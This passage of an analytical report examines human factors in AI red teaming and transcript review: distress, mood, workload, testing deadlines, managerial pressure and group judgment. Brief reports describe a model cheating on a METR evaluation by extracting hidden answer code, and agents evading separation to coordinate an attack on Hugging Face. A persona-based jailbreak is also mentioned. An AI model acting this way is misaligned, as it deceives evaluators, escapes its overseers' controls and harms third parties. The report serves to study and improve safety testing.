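This second result also bears on whether upset people make more mistakes. If they made many more, we would expect moderators to become more accurate when the material upset them less, but the researchers reported only that accuracy did not suffer. Distress may have little effect on accuracy in a short task, or the blur may have hidden just enough to offset any gain in accuracy. A short experiment also can't show how months of distress would affect accuracy.

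Attempts to improve moderators' mood have had mixed success. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* tested six measures for video moderators and found that interspersing positive videos or turning the images into cartoons significantly reduced negative emotions. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had over 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts and showed them pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. Accumulated negative feelings probably cancelled most of the benefit, and people who had moderated for longer had a worse experience.

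Spence and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between time in the job and distress. People who cope badly may leave, so a survey of those who remain can miss a gradual decline.

Greyscale or an adjustable blur would suit a team that tests image generators. Transcript reviewers mostly read text, where the harm comes from the meaning. A description of torture is just as distressing in greyscale, and reviewers can't judge it if it's too blurred to read.

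### Mood may help one task and hinder another

Writing attacks depends on new ideas, and some psychologists think these come more easily in a good mood. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, reviews studies in which people in a good mood thought more flexibly and creatively. One explanation is that positive emotions broaden the range of thoughts and actions that occur to a person, while negative emotions narrow it. If so, a tester in a good mood might try more kinds of attack than one in a bad mood, who might keep sending variations of the same attack.

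The results for low moods conflict, however. Among the studies that Mortágua reviews, one found that sadness narrowed people's focus, another found that sadness broadened it, and a third found no more broadening in a negative mood than in a neutral one. The researchers who found broadening thought that others had induced a mixture of sadness and other negative emotions, which would narrow focus instead. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the results conflicted, so it needs its own test. Laboratory measures of creativity may also be a poor guide to red teaming, where an unusual idea is of little use unless it breaks the model.

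A low mood might help with judging, because mildly unhappy people are hypothesised to be more sceptical and so less likely to accept an agent's plausible excuse for deleting a file. But scepticism can change how readily a reviewer reports a failure without improving their ability to recognise one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure.

| | Cheerful | Gloomy |
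|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Real failures caught, of 20 | 16 | 18 |
| False alarms, of 980 | 98 | 196 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The gloomy reviewer catches two more failures than the cheerful one but raises twice as many false alarms, and both have the same d′, meaning they are equally good at telling failures from acceptable outputs. In an experiment that counted only the lies people spotted, gloomy people would therefore seem more skilled than they are. A team could catch the two extra failures by asking its cheerful reviewers to flag outputs on weaker evidence.

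The ego depletion effect was close to zero when many laboratories tested it together, and effects of mood on creativity and scepticism deserve the same caution until they have passed tests of that size. Even if they are reliable in the laboratory, they concern mild, short-lived moods, so they wouldn't show that a reviewer with nightmares and intrusive thoughts becomes usefully sceptical.

### A simulation that assumed the effect of mood

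Mortágua's own project was software that chooses who should label each item, using people's mood and tiredness as well as their past accuracy. With simulated annotators, it led to fewer labelling errors than a system that used past accuracy alone. This is not direct evidence that mood affects annotation, because Mortágua set the effect in advance, with each point on a ten-point mood scale changing an annotator's accuracy by 6%.

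That number came from studies of productivity. In one of them, students who had watched comedy or eaten sugary snacks became happier by almost one point on a seven-point scale and about 12% more productive at adding up numbers against the clock. On a ten-point scale, this is about 8% per point. Mortágua lowered it to 6% because some of the gain could come from speed. But the studies don't show how much of the gain, if any, was in accuracy, because people can add up more numbers in an hour without getting a larger share right.

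The assumed effect is also large. If an annotator who is normally right 75% of the time had a three-point drop in mood, they would be right only 57% to 62% of the time, depending on whether the 6% loss per point means percentage points or a proportion of their usual accuracy. That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The software had access to the same mood scores that generated the errors, so its success shows only that such scores would be useful if mood had this effect.

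On a real team, workers who knew they would lose paid tasks if they scored low would also have a reason to claim they felt fine. The scores would then be less accurate, and a manager who used them to watch for distress would miss the people who most needed help.

### When protection gets in the way of testing

The evidence that exposure to harmful material can hurt people is stronger than the evidence that this harm makes their work worse. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, and preventing such harm is reason enough to protect testers. Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support to a firefighter's protective gear, which employers provide to prevent injuries, whether or not it helps put out fires.

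Some protections interfere with the work, so a company choosing between them still has to consider accuracy. Fully blurring material is one example, and letting testers choose their topics may be another. In the sample that Anthropic's reviewers labelled, attacks about child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were less common than attacks about discrimination or offensive language. Testers may have avoided the first group because it was upsetting, or insults may be easier to think of. In either case, the most serious harms could receive the least testing. A company could keep free choice and pay willing specialists to cover the topics that other testers leave out.

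If reviewers use a skip button mostly on the worst transcripts, the ones they read will make the model look safer than it is. The team should therefore count a skipped transcript as unread and offer it to another reviewer, without penalizing the person who skipped it.

A team could randomly choose which reviewers get a new protection first, since it would be wrong to upset reviewers on purpose to see whether they miss more failures. For two months, it might give half its reviewers a debrief after each session, plant the same failures in both groups' queues, and ask everyone to complete the CORE-10 in confidence. The debriefs would be worth keeping if they reduced distress and the hit rate stayed the same.

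## Workload, deadlines and pressure to release

Even a rested and cheerful reviewer can judge only what they have had time to read. People who answer sooner have gathered less evidence, so they make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many more failures reviewers miss when they have less time. Suppose each minute of reading adds an independent piece of evidence of the same strength. The evidence then grows in proportion to the time, while the random noise grows with the square root of the time, so d′ also grows with the square root. The rested reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 2.93 and caught 90% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. With half the time, d′ would be 2.93 × √0.5, or 2.07, and the reviewer would catch about 67% of failures at the same false alarm rate.

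But few teams have time to read every transcript carefully, and hurrying through more of them can be better than reading fewer with care. Suppose a queue of 400 transcripts contains 20 failures, and the reviewer has time to read only half of them properly. A random 200 transcripts would contain about 10 failures, of which the reviewer would catch 9. If the reviewer read all 400 at double speed, they would catch about 13 failures but raise 19 false alarms instead of about 10.

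This advantage disappears if the only sign of failure is a single command somewhere in a long transcript. A reviewer who reads half of every transcript then never sees half of these commands and catches about 9 of the 20 failures, the same number as a reviewer who reads half of the transcripts in full. Skimming should therefore work better on a chatbot that is rude throughout a conversation than on an agent that deletes one file.

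Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. In the original version, they also compare the items in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that added more to their workload. An item's weight w is the number of times the person chose it, and the overall score is Σ(w × r)/15, where r is the item's rating. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

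Two reviewers can have the same overall workload score but need different remedies. One who has five minutes for each simple transcript might rate time pressure at 90 and mental demand at 60. Another who has all day for a baffling transcript might rate them at 30 and 95. Both could average 60 across the six ratings, but the first needs more time and the second needs help with the transcript. The score also describes how the work felt, so a team has to measure accuracy separately.

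### Five minutes per task

People who rate AI answers for contractors often work against a timer. The union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours, and being paid for only five minutes if the check took ten.

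The same workers also had too little to do at times. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. The earlier research on attention suggests that both overload and monotony can make people miss things. A rater who waits all morning and rushes all afternoon might experience both, even if their average workload is moderate.

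More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because there was too little time. This may be the most responsible thing to do, but it can distort the results, as skipping upsetting transcripts can.

A former worker for the platform Outlier described a harsher arrangement for red teaming, in which testers had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if they couldn't. This rewards persistence, but it also encourages testers to use tricks they already know. Suppose a familiar trick works within two hours 80% of the time and a new idea works 20% of the time. A tester who tries the new idea can expect a quarter of the pay, although the company would learn more from it. Testers would also earn less as the model became safer. If the platform discards tasks that run out of time, the model's measured attack success rate will be too high.

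The union and its partner recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But a former rater, writing in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, also found the time too short for a considered result. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites Bloomberg, raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer.

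These accounts are good evidence that raters feel rushed, but none measures how many more mistakes they make as a result. A contractor could find out by having all its raters check the same answers, some with known faults, and giving a random half of the raters twice as long.

### Days or weeks to test a model

Outside evaluators face deadlines too, because developers often give them a new model only shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects testing times from METR's reports and from system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

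| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
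| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Developers often don't disclose how long outside tests took, so these models may not be typical. For o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, but the two figures would match if OpenAI counted only working days.

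Testing time in the table does not decline steadily. METR had about a week for GPT-4.5 and three weeks for GPT-5 six months later. The big drop seems to have come earlier. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight OpenAI employees and outside testers said they had only days for evaluations that would normally take months. They also said OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview, according to miclchen's figures.

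Some evaluators have said that limited time restricted their testing. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release, but gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) called their results on OpenAI's o1 preliminary and partial. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* that METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced better performance. If so, the short test underestimated what the model could do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

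A longer test can make a team much less likely to miss a weakness. In a simple model, suppose a team needs 40 working hours on average to find a particular weakness and is equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance of missing it in T hours is then e^(−T/40). The team would miss it 55% of the time in three eight-hour days and 5% of the time in fifteen.

In this model, halving the team's pace raises the chance of missing the weakness as much as halving the number of days. A tired team that needed 80 hours on average to find the weakness would miss it 22% of the time in fifteen days. Long hours are therefore a poor remedy for a short deadline. Three twelve-hour days provide 50% more hours than three eight-hour days, but the team gains nothing if its average pace falls by a third.

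More time may not help if evaluators can't agree on what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Another week of runs might have made each estimate more precise, but it would not have settled which one to use.

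### What "broken in six hours" means

A short test that does find a weakness is easier to interpret, but its length can still mislead. In 2026, The Indian Express carried a New York Times report that the UK AI Security Institute's red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips. This shows that a skilled team could get past the safeguards that quickly, but not how long other people would need.

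Six hours by the clock could be six hours of work by one person or 24 hours by four. The report also describes four of the institute's experts attacking another chatbot with a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions. A criminal without such a tool might take weeks, while one who had read about a similar attack might need ten minutes.

Luck also affects how long a team takes to succeed. If the team was equally likely to succeed at any moment, a single success after six hours is compatible with an average time of about 1.6 to 237 hours (a 95% confidence interval). If the next version of the model lasts twelve hours, the developer may have improved the safeguards, or the testers may have been unlucky or started tired after a week of other work.

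CSET (2025) describes a red-teaming result as a snapshot taken under specific conditions. Red teaming can reveal weaknesses, but it can't guarantee that none remain. CSET would like evaluators to be able to say that one system was tested better than another. Publishing the number of testers, their experience, their tools and the hours each worked would make such comparisons easier. Repeating the attack with several teams would be better still, because the spread in their times would show how much the result depended on the team.

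### More records than people can read

Sometimes a team has too much material to get through by any reasonable deadline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them separate from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

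Two METR employees and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to work out what had happened. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours, or more than seven eight-hour days each. They also had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, three people reading at 250 words a minute would need more than ten working years to finish them all.

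The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors. They still thought AI had let them understand the incident far faster than they could have on their own.

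Extra time did help. OpenAI originally planned for two days, and for most of the investigation the team had only about 285 transcripts. During the first two visits, the three investigators thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They were careful, and they need not have been tired to misunderstand this central fact. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

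With this much material, even a perfectly alert reader would miss most failures by never opening the transcripts that contain them. Such a team may gain more from choosing well what to read than from shorter shifts. It could read a random sample alongside the transcripts that software flags, to get some idea of what the software overlooks.

### When managers want the model to pass

Testers with enough time may still hesitate to report what they find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay.

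One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the engineers who defend the system) win, to avoid trouble later. Another said his team created fake disaster warnings while testing weather-prediction software. The leadership at first thought the warnings might work as publicity on social media. When the testers also paused the system's weather sensors, the leaders became furious and ordered them to stop the attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

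Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. Testers who see it happen may report less next time. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises the total penalty for mistakes depends on the penalty for each kind. If the penalty for a false alarm becomes k times as large, this threshold rises by ln(k)/d′.

For the rested reviewer with a d′ of 2.93, a fourfold increase would move the criterion from 0.18 to 0.65 and lower the hit rate from 90% to 79%, with no loss of ability. The testers in these interviews were in a worse position because their managers objected to correct findings. A tester is safest reporting nothing if a correct report brings them more trouble than a missed failure does.

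Targets could also narrow the search, as the list of harms did at the DEF CON event. A social media company gave one team of four a list of keywords, and each member watched for a different part of the list. An outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms from a government project and wrote prompts to see whether its chatbot would repeat them. One engineer said her company aimed only to avoid being the worst: "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant.

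Familiarity had a similar effect, which Ren and colleagues call organisational inertia. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs in that process and become less creative. Another recalled a manager telling testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. This may save time, but it means testers don't check whether those attacks still work.

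The red teams often had less experience and fewer people than the teams they tested. In one government project, the red team had six junior testers and the team it tested had 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester's day included reading about new threats, planning tests, setting up the software, attacking it, writing a report and suggesting fixes. When a deadline moves closer, a tester with this many tasks has to cut something, and the attacks are easier to shorten than the report the boss expects.

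These interviews, like Singh and colleagues', can't show how often managers discourage findings. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and more than half of all participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The two most striking accounts may describe the same exercise, because both came from outsourced testers who talked about false weather warnings and said their superiors wanted the blue team to win. The managers might also have had reasons that the testers didn't know about. A company that sorted its past faults, as suggested earlier, could also check whether it ignored more reports close to a release.

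Respected outside evaluators also have to consider their relationship with developers. During the Hugging Face investigation, investigators knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledges that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI had to approve the published text of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, because readers could not otherwise allow for them.

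### The comparison with financial audits

Financial auditors also work to a deadline when they check a client's claims. Many companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors do much of the work in the first months of the next year, a period known as the busy season. If crowded schedules make audits worse, companies with a December year-end should later have to correct their accounts more often than similar companies with a June year-end.

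Companies that end their year in June may be in other industries or keep better records, so a difference in corrections would not prove that overworked auditors caused it. Companies that change their year-end but keep the same auditor would provide a fairer test, because researchers could compare each company before and after the change.

Even a clear result for auditors would apply only partly to AI. Auditors can prepare for a busy season that comes at the same time each year, whereas Anthropic requested outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on what it called "fairly short notice", according to miclchen. Auditors also follow established standards and often return to a client whose accounts they know. AI evaluators may have to invent tests for abilities the previous model lacked, so losing a week could set them back more. On the other hand, clients pay their auditors, while METR took no payment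 from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from free computing credits.

AI evaluators could study how deadlines affect their own work without waiting for better research on auditors. A team with three weeks to test a model could record when it finds each weakness, then count how many it would have missed by stopping after three days. That count would probably be too high, because a team that knows it has only three days will try its most promising attacks first. To correct for this, the evaluator could give a second team of similar skill the same model and a real three-day deadline.

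## When teams find more and when they mislead each other

A manager who can't move a deadline may add people instead. Two testers can try more attacks in a day than one, and a second reviewer may catch what the first overlooked. But people in a team wait for their turn to speak, tell each other things they already know and copy one another's verdicts.

### Inventing attacks together or apart

In an influential 1957 book, Osborn recommended brainstorming, in which a group thinks up ideas together, for solving problems. Psychologists tested it by comparing real groups with nominal groups, in which the same number of people work alone and the researchers pool their ideas. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block found that nominal groups produced twice as many ideas as real groups. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier research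 and found that real groups produced fewer and worse ideas. The gap was wider for larger groups and for groups whose members spoke their ideas instead of writing them down.

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why groups produce less than people working alone. Group members might leave the work to others (free riding), worry about looking foolish (evaluation apprehension) or lose time because only one person can speak at once (production blocking). People did produce more when they expected the researchers to assess them personally rather than as a group. But groups still did much worse than people working alone, even when nobody had anything to gain from free riding. Worry about being judged reduced the output of people working alone, but the experiments did not show that it mattered more in groups, so it probably wasn't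 the main cause. Production blocking accounted for most of the loss when Diehl and Stroebe manipulated it directly.

If four people share a one-hour meeting equally, each has 15 minutes to speak, whereas each would have the full hour working alone. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx also proposed that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with thinking of the next one.

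A red team that gathers around one screen has the same bottleneck and must also wait for the model to answer. Giving each tester their own chat window would remove the bottleneck, but according to Stroebe and Diehl, even the most successful remedies for blocking only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

They attribute the continued popularity of group sessions to an "illusion of group effectivity". In a hypothetical red team, four testers would each find 6 weaknesses alone, for a total of 18 after merging duplicates, but they find only 12 when working together in one room. Each tester sees the group find twice as many as they could have found alone, even though the team finds a third fewer than it would have if they had worked separately.

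Red teaming differs from brainstorming because testers immediately see whether an idea works. If one tester discovers that a model answers requests it would normally refuse when it writes as a fictional chemist, the others can build on that. A sensible compromise would be to attack separately, meet to share what worked, and then split up again. It is hard to tell from past exercises whether this is best, because the individual and team-based exercises in Feffer and colleagues' survey also differed in their targets, instructions and participants.

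Teams also have problems that separate screens would not solve. Taguchi, Matsumoto and colleagues interviewed red-team members and coordinators of cybersecurity exercises for *Understanding the Challenges in Red Team Exercises from Multiple Stakeholder Perspectives*. They found a lack of skill in attacking and gaps in motivation between the parties to an exercise.

Testers who work separately may still all try the same attacks. To prevent this, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, used software to write a different assignment for each attack. The software drew at random from lists of rules to break, levels of aggression, uses of the chatbot and, for attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes, demographic groups to target. The tester then chose a topic. In January 2024, 225 people wrote 8,360 conversations this way.

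Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from STAR, Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON event into twenty themes. By their counts, the three most common themes made up 56% of the STAR sample, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's assignments therefore didn't spread testers more widely across themes, but they did let the designers choose the topics. STAR's testers concentrated on gender, race and medicine, as intended, while Anthropic's testers, who chose their own topics, concentrated on crime and sexual stories. Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed assignments could make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving specialists the assignments only as inspiration.

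### Evidence that only one person has

A group judging evidence, unlike one inventing attacks, may need to combine what its members know. For example, three reviewers might meet to decide whether a model is safe to release. All three know the same four reassuring test results, and each has also found two worrying transcripts that the others haven't seen. Each reviewer alone has four reasons to release the model and two not to, but together they have four reasons to release it and six not to.

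Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and Stasser and Titus introduced experiments on it in 1985. Jarrett (2009), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, in which groups spent most of their time discussing what all their members already knew.

This pattern could arise by chance, without anyone deliberately hiding anything. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any given thing they know, a test result known to all three has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), while a transcript known to only one has a 40% chance. After the meeting, each reviewer knows the four reassuring results, their own two transcripts and, on average, 1.6 of their colleagues' four. That makes four reassuring results against an average of 3.6 transcripts, which still favours release.

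Groups may choose badly even when all their members want the best choice. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid participants for choosing the best of several candidates, so everyone in a group had the same goal. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Those participants had to rely on memory, whereas a review team can circulate its transcripts. The meta-analysis also found that groups shared more when their discussion was structured, when members cooperated and when the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Deciding whether an agent copied its result from a blog post is such a task, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release usually isn't. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group has to discuss and think about its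 information intensively and without bias. A longer meeting would therefore not help much if people spent it on the four results they all knew. The chair could instead ask reviewers to send in their findings beforehand, then start the meeting with those that only one person has.

### Following the first verdict

Reviewers can influence one another without meeting. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women from the English mammogram trial to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not.

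When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. When the first reader did not recall a woman, seeing the decision made almost no difference. In Cooper and colleagues' model, for women at their first screening, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had passed in both cases.

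One explanation is that first readers pass about 95% of women, so the second reader learns little from a pass but takes a recall as a sign that there is something to find. Reviewers who can see earlier verdicts in a transcript queue might likewise repeat each other's false alarms but not each other's misses.

Most centres skip arbitration, the extra review that settles disagreements, when both readers want a recall. A second reader who goes along with a mistaken recall can therefore prevent the review that might have corrected it. Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could. They found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% of women respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

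Some of the difference in recalls must have a cause other than copying, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. Differences between centres may not explain all of it either, because Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls at six centres that used both arrangements.

A first verdict can sway later reviewers more when it comes from someone senior to them. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 readers who examined 83,265 sets of mammograms in Scotland. Second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion, and they agreed with it more when the first reader had more experience than they did. The gap in experience accounted for about 16% of the variation in agreement across pairs of readers (a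 correlation of −0.395).

De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's agreement and the number of cancers it detected. But their data did not include cancers that appeared between screenings, so they may have missed some of the harm. They also could not tell which second readers had looked at the first reader's opinion.

When a junior reviewer defers to a senior colleague, the junior's verdicts can improve while the team catches fewer failures. If the senior misses 10% of failures and the junior misses 30%, the junior can cut their misses to 10% by copying the senior, but the team will then also miss 10%. If the two worked independently and their misses were unrelated, the team would miss only 3%.

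### Whether a second checker makes people careless

People may also put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone because they know someone else will check. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek (2024) reviews the evidence in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In studies using a simulated chemical plant, people who shared the job of checking automated decisions checked less than people who worked alone. In one of these studies, the two partners together checked no more than one person alone.

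The effect seems to depend on what people know about their partner. In a proofreading experiment, people who checked a document after a highly reliable checker spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable checker did not. In interviews, healthcare workers said that double-checking drug doses can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, and that people neglect the checks when short of time.

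Cymek then had people search images for rare targets, in a task that resembled reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person couldn't see what the first had marked, Cymek found no sign of loafing. Second searchers who could see the marks spent less time searching than the first, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs together found more targets than people who worked alone.

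Only large differences can be detected reliably with groups of this size, so some loafing may have gone unnoticed. But a modest amount of loafing wouldn't cancel the benefit of a second check. If a reviewer working alone misses 20% of failures, a pair whose misses are unrelated will still miss fewer as long as each partner misses less than 45%, because 0.45² is about 0.20.

A second check also produces more false alarms per discovery than the first. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. The first readers recalled about four healthy women for every cancer they found, while the second readers recalled between six and seven.

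How a team combines verdicts can matter as much as how many it collects. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, and their errors are independent. If the team reports every transcript with at least one flag, it misses 0.8% of failures but also reports about 140 of 980 harmless transcripts. If it requires two flags, it reports about 7 harmless transcripts but misses 10.4% of failures. Having someone look more closely at each transcript with a single flag could remove many of the false alarms without losing the extra failures caught.

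### Failures that everyone misses

Most of these calculations assume that reviewers' misses are unrelated, but reviewers with the same training and instructions are likely to miss some of the same failures. The next table compares reviewers whose misses are unrelated with reviewers who all miss the same 10% of failures. In both cases, each reviewer alone misses 20% of failures.

| Number of reviewers | Share missed by all, if misses are unrelated | Share missed by all, if 10% of failures are invisible to everyone |
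|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

In the last column, reviewers can see only 90% of failures. A reviewer who misses 20% of all failures therefore misses the 10% that are invisible and another 10% that are visible, which is one in nine of the visible ones. Three reviewers all miss a given visible failure with a probability of (1/9)³, so together they miss 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1% of all failures. Adding a fourth reviewer like the others barely helps, but one who can see half of the failures that are invisible to the rest would reduce the share missed to about 5%.

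A manager could not tell which column their team was in from each reviewer's hit rate alone. Comparing the reviewers' reports can also be misleading, as with the mammogram figures. If two readers each catch a share h of cancers and their misses are unrelated, the second finds (1 − h) new cancers for every one the first found. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82, which would make h about 87% and mean that less than 2% of cancers escaped both. But in a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, two readers working blind caught only 83% of cancers. Some of the other 17% may have been too small to see at screening. Adding more readers would not have found those, just as adding more reviewers will not find a failure that leaves no trace in the transcript.

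Whole exercises can also share a blind spot. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot had behaved badly. About 30% of these were mainly about advice and recommendations, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations in the three red-teaming samples combined. Part of the gap is deliberate, since a red team looking for hate speech has no reason to ask for holiday tips. Users may also flag an answer because it is useless rather than dangerous. But nobody would have noticed the gap by counting how many people took part in the three exercises.

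### Choosing reviewers who notice different things

Weidinger and colleagues tried to reduce shared blind spots by matching reviewers to the type of harm. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group usually judged the result. For comparison, they also had outsiders judge some of these conversations.

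Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases. Outsiders said so less often, but the size of the gap is uncertain because Weidinger and colleagues give the outsiders' rate as 30% in their text and 39% in a table. The difference was clearer for hate speech (50% versus 41%) than for stereotypes (44% versus 41%, which could be due to chance).

A higher rate doesn't prove that members were more accurate, because they may just have needed less evidence before reporting harm, and there was no answer key. In the reasons they gave, members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something a user had said. A team with both may therefore miss fewer failures than a team with only one. Matching testers to the group made no clear difference to attack writing, where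 members and outsiders succeeded about equally often with attacks involving stereotypes about that group.

STAR also has a procedure for handling disagreement. Two people rate a conversation on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. If their ratings differ by at least two points, a third person, the arbitrator, reads the conversation and both sets of reasons and adds a verdict. Because the first two give their ratings before seeing each other's, neither can follow the other, as some of the English mammogram readers seem to have done.

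Weidinger and colleagues report that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. Some disputes were about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype breaks the rules. Settling that question would take a clearer rule rather than more reviewers. The researchers did not test whether arbitrators' verdicts were more accurate than those of the first two raters.

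Arbitration also can't catch a failure that both reviewers pass, because only disagreements go to a third person. A team could look for such failures by sending the arbitrator a random sample of conversations that both reviewers passed, mixed with disputed ones so that the arbitrator can't tell which is which.

### A safety threshold decided by survey

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that can do this has to meet stricter safety requirements. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reports that none of them believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within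 three months.

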